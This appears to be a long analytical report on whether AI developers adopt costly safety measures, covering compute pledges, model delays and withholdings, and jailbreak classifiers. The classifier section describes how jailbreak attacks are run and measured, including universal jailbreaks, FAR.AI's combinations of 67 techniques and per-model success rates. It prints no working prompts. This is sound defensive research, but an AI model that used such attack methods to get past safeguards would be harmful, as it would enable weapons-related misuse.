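| Anthropic, 2026 | From the start, for safeguards it only recommends to the industry | Compare itself with rivals in a Risk Report if it relies on their behaviour to justify a high risk |

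OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the recent ones because the company would have to admit publicly that it was using it. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but that would demand little if the rival had almost no safeguards. Google DeepMind treats some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

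The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in July 2026 that four developers had weakened their pledges to pause. Such pledges have proved much less durable than the frameworks that contained them. Williams and Freund had worried in March that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. The Index's finding doesn't show whether Anthropic influenced any other company, because all these companies face similar competition.

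Anthropic and OpenAI now both say that stopping AI development shouldn't be left to a single company. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should be able to slow AI development or halt it temporarily, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. A company also gives up little by calling for a pause while one seems unlikely.

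### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to working out how to control AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

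After Leike left, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. That summer he described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI also told US senators that it had never meant the pledge for a single team. But the original announcement had tied the computing power to one research problem. "Safety efforts" could also include routine testing and filtering of products, which OpenAI would have had to pay for anyway.

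The promise was smaller than it sounded, even as first written. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 units, or five a year for four years. If the company was using 300 units a year by 2025, five units would be less than 2% of that year's use. The wording also allowed OpenAI to provide most of the promised computing power near the end of the period, in 2027, so nobody could prove in 2024 that it had broken the promise.

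Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI hasn't published how it divides its computing power. The accounts of former staff are still fairly strong evidence, since several people agreed and Leike spoke openly. They fit the claim that developers neglect costly, hidden measures. The pledge was public, but OpenAI couldn't use any chip it gave the team for products, and customers wouldn't have noticed whether the team got its chips.

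### Why Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise

When Anthropic's ASL-3 promise took effect in May 2025, the company accepted new security controls for its staff and filters that sometimes block legitimate customers. It later wrote that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs".

The most important difference was that the safeguards, though expensive, let Anthropic release and sell Opus 4. Keeping the promise about state-backed attackers might have left the company with nothing new to sell for years. At OpenAI, no release depended on the Superalignment team getting its chips, so a manager could refuse each request without delaying a product.

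ASL-3 was also achievable, because Anthropic could describe the necessary filters, build them and test them. But nobody knew how to stop the best state hackers while continuing to develop AI quickly. Karnofsky concludes that promises work best when they are ambitious but within reach, just as a runner does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

Anthropic also had an official clearly in charge of the RSP, who met regularly with the many departments involved and had a published standard to point to. These departments had to build the filters into products, handle complaints from blocked customers, judge requests for exemptions and make sure that the cloud companies used the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP, although he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

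Visibility probably helped. Customers and outside researchers can test the filters, while only OpenAI knows how it allocates its chips. Shortly before the deadline, Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3's protection against insiders, which was among the hardest parts to observe. But visibility doesn't explain why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped the other, since a pause would have been at least as easy to see.

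### A delay that no promise required

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier developer would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next generation of models by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and the security of its weights. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

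It isn't entirely clear what Anthropic postponed. Nolan reports that it pushed back training, while Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Delaying training would be the greater sacrifice, because it also delays the company's own use of the model. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

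The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and didn't present it as a response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers now need to slow down. He also proposes laws to limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic isn't pushing hard enough for regulation.

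The delay is evidence that Anthropic was still willing to pause after removing its commitment to do so. It was also costly, and rivals were free to continue in the meantime. But Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait until its safeguards were ready. It also announced the delay to a large audience while protesters and former employees were criticising the company. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't expect the six-week delay to do much damage.

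## Filters against dangerous requests

The filters that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are the best-documented case of a frontier developer adopting an expensive safety measure. They use computing power, turn away some legitimate customers and need work from many parts of the company. Anthropic has published figures for the first two, and outsiders have tested how well the filters work.

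### How a classifier screens a conversation

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get past this training. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. Someone who finds one can reuse it at every stage of a project. A classifier adds a second line of defence by scoring how dangerous a piece of text is. Unlike the model, it doesn't also have to be helpful or hold a conversation.

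Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trained its first set of classifiers. It wrote rules about which content to allow, which permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. It then used Claude to help write many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. It translated some of these, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. It also included harmless requests from a contractor to teach the classifiers not to block ordinary questions.

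The finished system handles an exchange in three steps:

1. An input classifier scores the user's message. If the score is above a set threshold, the system refuses.
2. If the message passes, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the text as it appears.
3. If that score crosses its own threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless even if it is very accurate. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous and the filter blocks 5,000, including all 100. It misjudges only about one request in 2,000, but 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

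### The first system, February 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model protected by it answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic revised it.

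The company tested the revised system with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The system needed 23.7% more computing power than the unprotected model. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but this was a difference of only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance.

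Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed them. Still, the result shows that the filters made an attack much more work but not impossible.

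### The second system, January 2026

The first system's output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss an answer that was dangerous only in context. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the question and answer together. The new classifier cut the rate of serious failures in human testing by more than half, but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

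Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how they then brought the cost down. As a model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A simple formula called a linear probe can turn them into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a stands for the activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over recent words so that a single alarming word doesn't block an answer.

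The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Out of 100,000 exchanges, 50 end in a refusal. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms use a little computing power and don't lose Anthropic a customer.

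| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of production traffic |
| Human attacks on the system | About 3,700 hours in the public trial | 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That overstates what the new design achieved, because a later build of the old design, which Cunningham and colleagues also measured, refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new system's rate is just under a third lower than that.

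The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. The saving in computing power is much better established. On the paper's figures, the new system uses 3.5% as much as the old one.

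Some customers probably get more refusals than others. In the team's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist who works on viruses may regularly run into filters that a novelist never notices.

### What the filters cost in money

A service that spends $1 billion a year on inference (running a finished model for its users) would spend another $237 million with the first system and about $10 million with the second.

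Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that for some models the classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs" and cut into Anthropic's margins. At that rate, a service with a $1 billion inference bill would spend about $50 million of it on classifiers. Only Anthropic can check the figure against its accounts.

The 5% and 1% figures are compatible. Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, and the same classifier would make up a larger share of the cost of running a small, cheap one. Some models may also still have had older filters when Amodei wrote.

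Amodei worries that companies could fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each saves money by removing its classifiers although everyone would be safer if all kept them. If filters cost as much as the first system did, a company that dropped them could undercut its rivals considerably. At a cost of 1%, it would gain very little, so the research has made filters easier to keep as well as to adopt. But a rival without filters could still win over customers whose requests Claude wrongly refuses.

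### Why Anthropic didn't wait for a lower price

Anthropic deployed its classifiers about eight months before it published the more efficient version. That counts against the idea that developers wait for a safety measure to become efficient before adopting it. Overhead and refusals did affect the timing, however. Anthropic didn't deploy the prototype, and Cunningham and colleagues write that both problems made the first system less practical to use.

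Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) seems to have led the company to prioritize its classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it hoped the classifiers would let it release models that crossed the policy's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Three months later it used them for that purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to make its models resist jailbreaks.

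The policy also helped with the engineering work, which neither set of published figures includes. That work depends on people in different departments who have other priorities and their own opinions about what is dangerous. Karnofsky expects that without a shared goal, only some of them would have taken it seriously, which would have left the filters weak.

Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he has a reason to credit it. But he also criticised much of it and led the effort to rewrite it, which makes his praise for this part more credible.

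OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent with several layers of safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems use a first filter that needs little compute to detect sensitive topics, and run a classifier that needs more compute only on content about those topics. OpenAI therefore described a two-stage design before Anthropic published its own, although OpenAI's first stage screens for topics and Anthropic's screens for signs of an attack.

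Amodei acknowledged in January 2026 that some other companies had classifiers too, but said that not all did. Classifiers are of little use for openly released models such as Meta's Llama, because anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

### Four models under the same attacks

By mid-2026 every leading developer's models had safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research group FAR.AI, compared how well these worked. In June and July the researchers attacked the flagship models of four developers through the ordinary paid interface that business customers use.

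The team collected 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. It then tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, on requests about five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Combinations that did well on a small sample of requests were tested on a larger one. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if, in the end, it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject.

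| Model | Random combinations that worked, out of 1,000 | Expert combinations that worked, out of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The two sums above $14,000 are statistical lower bounds, since the team found no universal jailbreak for either model and can't know whether one exists. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. These costs are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a terrorist would pay.

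The gap is too large for scoring errors to explain. Timm and colleagues graded answers automatically and checked 600 grades by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true counts for Gemini and Grok are probably higher. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every combination, so the strong results weren't limited to the newest releases.

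Grok's results show that a company can improve its defenses in one subject without improving them in others. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3, but none that worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model was about as vulnerable as the older one or more vulnerable.

The study left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it has tested. The study also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, and jailbreaks can make a model less competent. Two jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's first filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Timm and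 colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this loss disappears as models improve.

FAR.AI also works with some of the companies it ranks. It tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's earlier findings led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. That testing may have given OpenAI practice against this kind of attack, but FAR.AI had tested Google's models too. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 probably helped OpenAI more.

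### A minimum standard taken from competitors

FAR.AI published a minimum standard along with the results. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques can reliably get dangerous, usable instructions out of it. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so a developer can't pass by blocking a published list.

FAR.AI set the standard at a level that developers can reach with publicly described defences, which several of them already use. These include filters on requests and answers, monitors that check a model's private reasoning, and probes like Anthropic's. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because the standard leaves out many attacks. If a model fails, its developer has left a weakness that competitors have already fixed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy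 AI systems.

Under the standard, it is therefore hard to blame the delay in good filters on a lack of technical knowledge. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop the best state hackers from stealing a model's weights, nobody had solved that problem, but two companies had already run strong filters for a year. Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering.

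Computing costs don't explain the weak results for Gemini and Grok either. Anthropic had published its 1% design six months before the test, and Google can afford an extra $10 million for every $1 billion it spends on inference. A late start is a better explanation, because Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair. Filters also take engineering work and annoy customers, and a company without a policy like the RSP may find it harder to make its departments accept these drawbacks.

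### Replies and later tests

FAR.AI sent the full results to the companies before publishing. Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said the results shouldn't be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah added that Google tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment. OpenAI didn't respond to a reporter's questions, and neither did SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes Grok.

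Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure the harm they could do. But FAR.AI applied the same definition to all four models, so differences in severity can't explain why it found 249 for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT. Developers have since started working on a common measure. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Google, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

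Later results show the same pattern, with a smaller gap. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

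Google's model failed about two to four times as often as OpenAI's. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding within about 12 tries on Gemini 4 Neon and 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't show whether Google improved after July, because Gray Swan uses different attacks and counts single successes rather than universal jailbreaks.

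Outside weapons, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found a wider gap between models. About 2% of its attacks worked on Anthropic's model and 62% on Google's Gemini, which often gave explicit guidance when asked about self-harm.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. Such an index makes it harder for a developer to look safe by having its model refuse customers' harmless requests.

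### What an ordinary customer can't tell

When FAR.AI asked its questions about chemical weapons and explosives directly, without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them. A customer, journalist or official who tried a few such questions would have concluded that Gemini and Grok were as well protected as Claude and GPT. All four companies had the visible part of the measure, which is refusing plain requests, but their safeguards differed in how well they withstood a determined attacker. This fits the subtler form of the claim, that developers do the visible part and save on the rest.

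Anthropic and OpenAI are exceptions to that pattern. Both worked on the less visible part for about a year before FAR.AI publicly credited them for it in its ranking. Anthropic had also paid outsiders early on to try to break its filters, and it published the result when one of them succeeded.

Outsiders can now test these filters far more easily than they can check weight security, because they need only a paid account and some skill. But they still depend on the developers' tolerance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use, and that the usual legal protection for security researchers may not apply. Confidentiality agreements can also stop researchers from publishing flaws they find.

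## Products withheld, restricted or changed at a commercial cost

A developer that withholds a model turns away all of its potential customers, rather than only some of them as filters do. Customers and rivals usually notice, so this restraint is costly and visible. In the seven best-known cases from 2022 to 2026, the developer acted on its own initiative in four, and after a lawsuit or under pressure from the US government in the other three.

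### Two delays before 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't sell it until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months later, so Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market. Anthropic said it had wanted to use the model for safety research and avoid speeding up the competition. But in 2022 Anthropic was about a year old and had never sold a product, and nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so the sacrifice must have looked much smaller then than it does now.

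The second case is gpt-oss, the model whose weights OpenAI released for free in 2025. On 11 July, days before the planned launch, Altman postponed it without setting a new date. He said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

OpenAI's stated reason for the second delay is credible, because it did run unusually thorough tests on this model, but it may have had other reasons too. It had already postponed the model in June, when Altman mentioned an unexpected research result, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second delay. OpenAI may have wanted to improve its own model before people compared the two, though three weeks isn't long for that. The delay cost OpenAI very little revenue, since it was going to give the model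 away.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up much more with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic let its staff use an early version from 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because attackers could use the same capabilities. It instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

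DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the programme's partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. A few outsiders gained access through a contractor on the first day, but ordinary customers had no access to a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

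Amodei put the delay at four months in an October post, which Constantin (2026) describes in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He counted from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, and wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His count is generous, because every new model needs some testing, and OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4. The nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June are a fairer measure. Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos throughout, so the company lost sales but still had the model's help with its own work.

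Anthropic's safety framework didn't require any of this, according to a footnote in the system card, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. The company said it was waiting for better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model. The programmer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams.

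A shortage of computing power may also have played a part. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that about 50 organisations had access by the end of April, and that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals and that new users might crowd out the government. A spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

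That denial is hard to accept completely. One outside guess was that Mythos would cost at least twice as much to run until newer chips arrived. In July, many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. But a shortage of chips alone doesn't explain why the company forbade its partners to use the model for anything except security, since it could have raised prices or limited how much each customer used.

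The White House's refusal also makes it harder to judge how much credit Anthropic deserves for restricting the model. The company chose to do so in April, but by May it wanted to share the model more widely than the government would accept.

### Hacking skills removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used to train the model further. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these changes scored 90.5%. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

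The cut lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But the previous model had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The loss mainly affects customers who want help with security work, since Moonshot says it kept the model's general coding skills.

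Fear of regulation is a plausible second motive. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. A week is too short to retrain a large model, so the proposal can't have prompted the decision unless Moonshot knew about it in advance. The company had more time to react to foreign governments. British and American officials tested its previous model in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

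Customers can test K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's apps, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so outsiders can't verify how much skill the filtering removed. Moonshot volunteered the comparison, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls its account frank and unusual for a model launch. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and people with enough data and computing power could then train some of the missing skill back in.

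### Protections for teenagers in ChatGPT

ChatGPT had no parental controls until September 2025, although many teenagers used it. The risk had been public since at least October 2024, when a mother sued Character.AI, another chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI added the controls only after Adam Raine's parents sued it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
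| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI, which says the same day that it will soon introduce parental controls |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages, on the day Raine's father testifies in the Senate |
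| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the parental controls |
| 6 November 2025 | Families and users file seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over deaths |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI begins to roll out age estimation |

OpenAI released the controls 34 days after the first suit. It said on 2 September that the work was already under way, which is probably true, because a company would struggle to build such a feature in a month. The suit may therefore have affected when OpenAI released controls that it would have built eventually. The regulator's order came too late to explain the first promises, but it may have influenced the decision on age estimation.

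OpenAI also finished the cheaper measure, parental controls, first. These affect only families that choose to set them up, whereas age estimation affects everyone, because the system treats adults as teenagers when it is unsure, and they must then prove their age to get the full product. Age estimation took almost five months from the first suit. It is also technically harder, so the order of the two measures only modestly supports the claim about cost.

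### The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, then found prompts that made Fable 5 give restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior officials on 11 June.

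At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order not to give any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what led to this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the concern and the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

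Politics may have influenced the order too. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The policy expert Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

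Anthropic's later tests suggest that the danger was small. Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has a stake in this result, but others can repeat most of the comparison. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

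The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best model. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic accepted these costs under threat of a penalty, although it apparently thought they would do very little to reduce the risk.

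Anthropic had no choice about the shutdown, so the evidence in this case about what developers do willingly comes from the calls beforehand. If Sacks is right, officials asked for a costly and visible precaution, and Anthropic declined because it judged the risk to be minor. Two months earlier, it had withheld a similar model without being asked.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners at the government's request (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The restriction lasted 13 days, until OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July (Stan,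 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a limited-release process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. The company said it was cooperating because this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It also wanted stronger safeguards and a staged release for safety reasons. The largest model, Sol, hadn't reached the Critical level for hacking, but tests can't cover every use.

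Safety concerns about new abilities would have justified holding back only Sol, but the preview also covered two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Fear of the government better explains why OpenAI held back the smaller models too. After the order against Anthropic, an official had said that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first, and OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test.

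### Testing the explanations

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Claude in 2022, gpt-oss, Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6, for the smaller models at least |
| Liability | Protections for teenagers | All the others |
| Fear of regulation | GPT-5.6, age estimation, perhaps Kimi | Claude in 2022, gpt-oss |
| Scarce computing power | Mythos Preview in part, perhaps Claude in 2022 | gpt-oss, Kimi, protections for teenagers |
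| Publicity | Mythos Preview, Kimi | Claude in 2022, GPT-5.6 |
| Large customers wanting exclusive access | The limits on Mythos Preview after April | All the others |

OpenAI responded quickly to lawsuits, but a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed. Raine's parents could cite their child's conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody can yet sue over a biological weapon that a model might help someone build, so liability puts little pressure on developers to prevent the rarest and worst harms. The suit against Character.AI seems to have had little effect on OpenAI, which suggests that developers respond mainly to suits against themselves.

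Scarce computing power can't explain the two cases that involve open weights. Open weights let other people run a model on their own machines, so more people can use gpt-oss or Kimi without running it on the developer's chips.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because a warning that a model is too good at hacking to release also advertises the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see such warnings as marketing, and points out that the public got a version of Mythos only two months later. Axios made a similar observation in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. Publicity also required much less than Anthropic did. The company could have issued the same warning and released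 the model within days, without the extra staff or the filters that annoyed its customers.

Anthropic later used the episode for publicity. In October, Amodei replied to a critic with a post listing nine decisions, including the delay of Mythos, that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. The post received more than 800,000 views, but it doesn't show what his motive was in April. The 2022 case is better evidence that publicity wasn't the main motive, because Anthropic said nothing about Claude until the following year.

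Anthropic's partners stood to gain from exclusive access, since they could repair their software before anyone else had the tool. But the company says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it chose new partners whose software would cause catastrophic damage if attacked, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also tried to more than double the number of partners within a month, which would have made access less exclusive. The US government was the customer that most clearly wanted to limit access, and it worried about its own use of the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use Mythos while the administration was still trying to blacklist the company.

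Conviction therefore remains the best explanation for several of the voluntary cases, and it also fits Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. But restraint cost less than it appears to have in all four voluntary cases. Anthropic didn't know in 2022 how large the market would be, OpenAI was giving its model away, and Moonshot cut a skill that most of its customers don't pay for. With Mythos, Anthropic had a lead of several months. In the adoption model, d was small each time. None of the three developers withheld its main product while a close rival was selling an equally good one.

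### Restraint that nobody hears about

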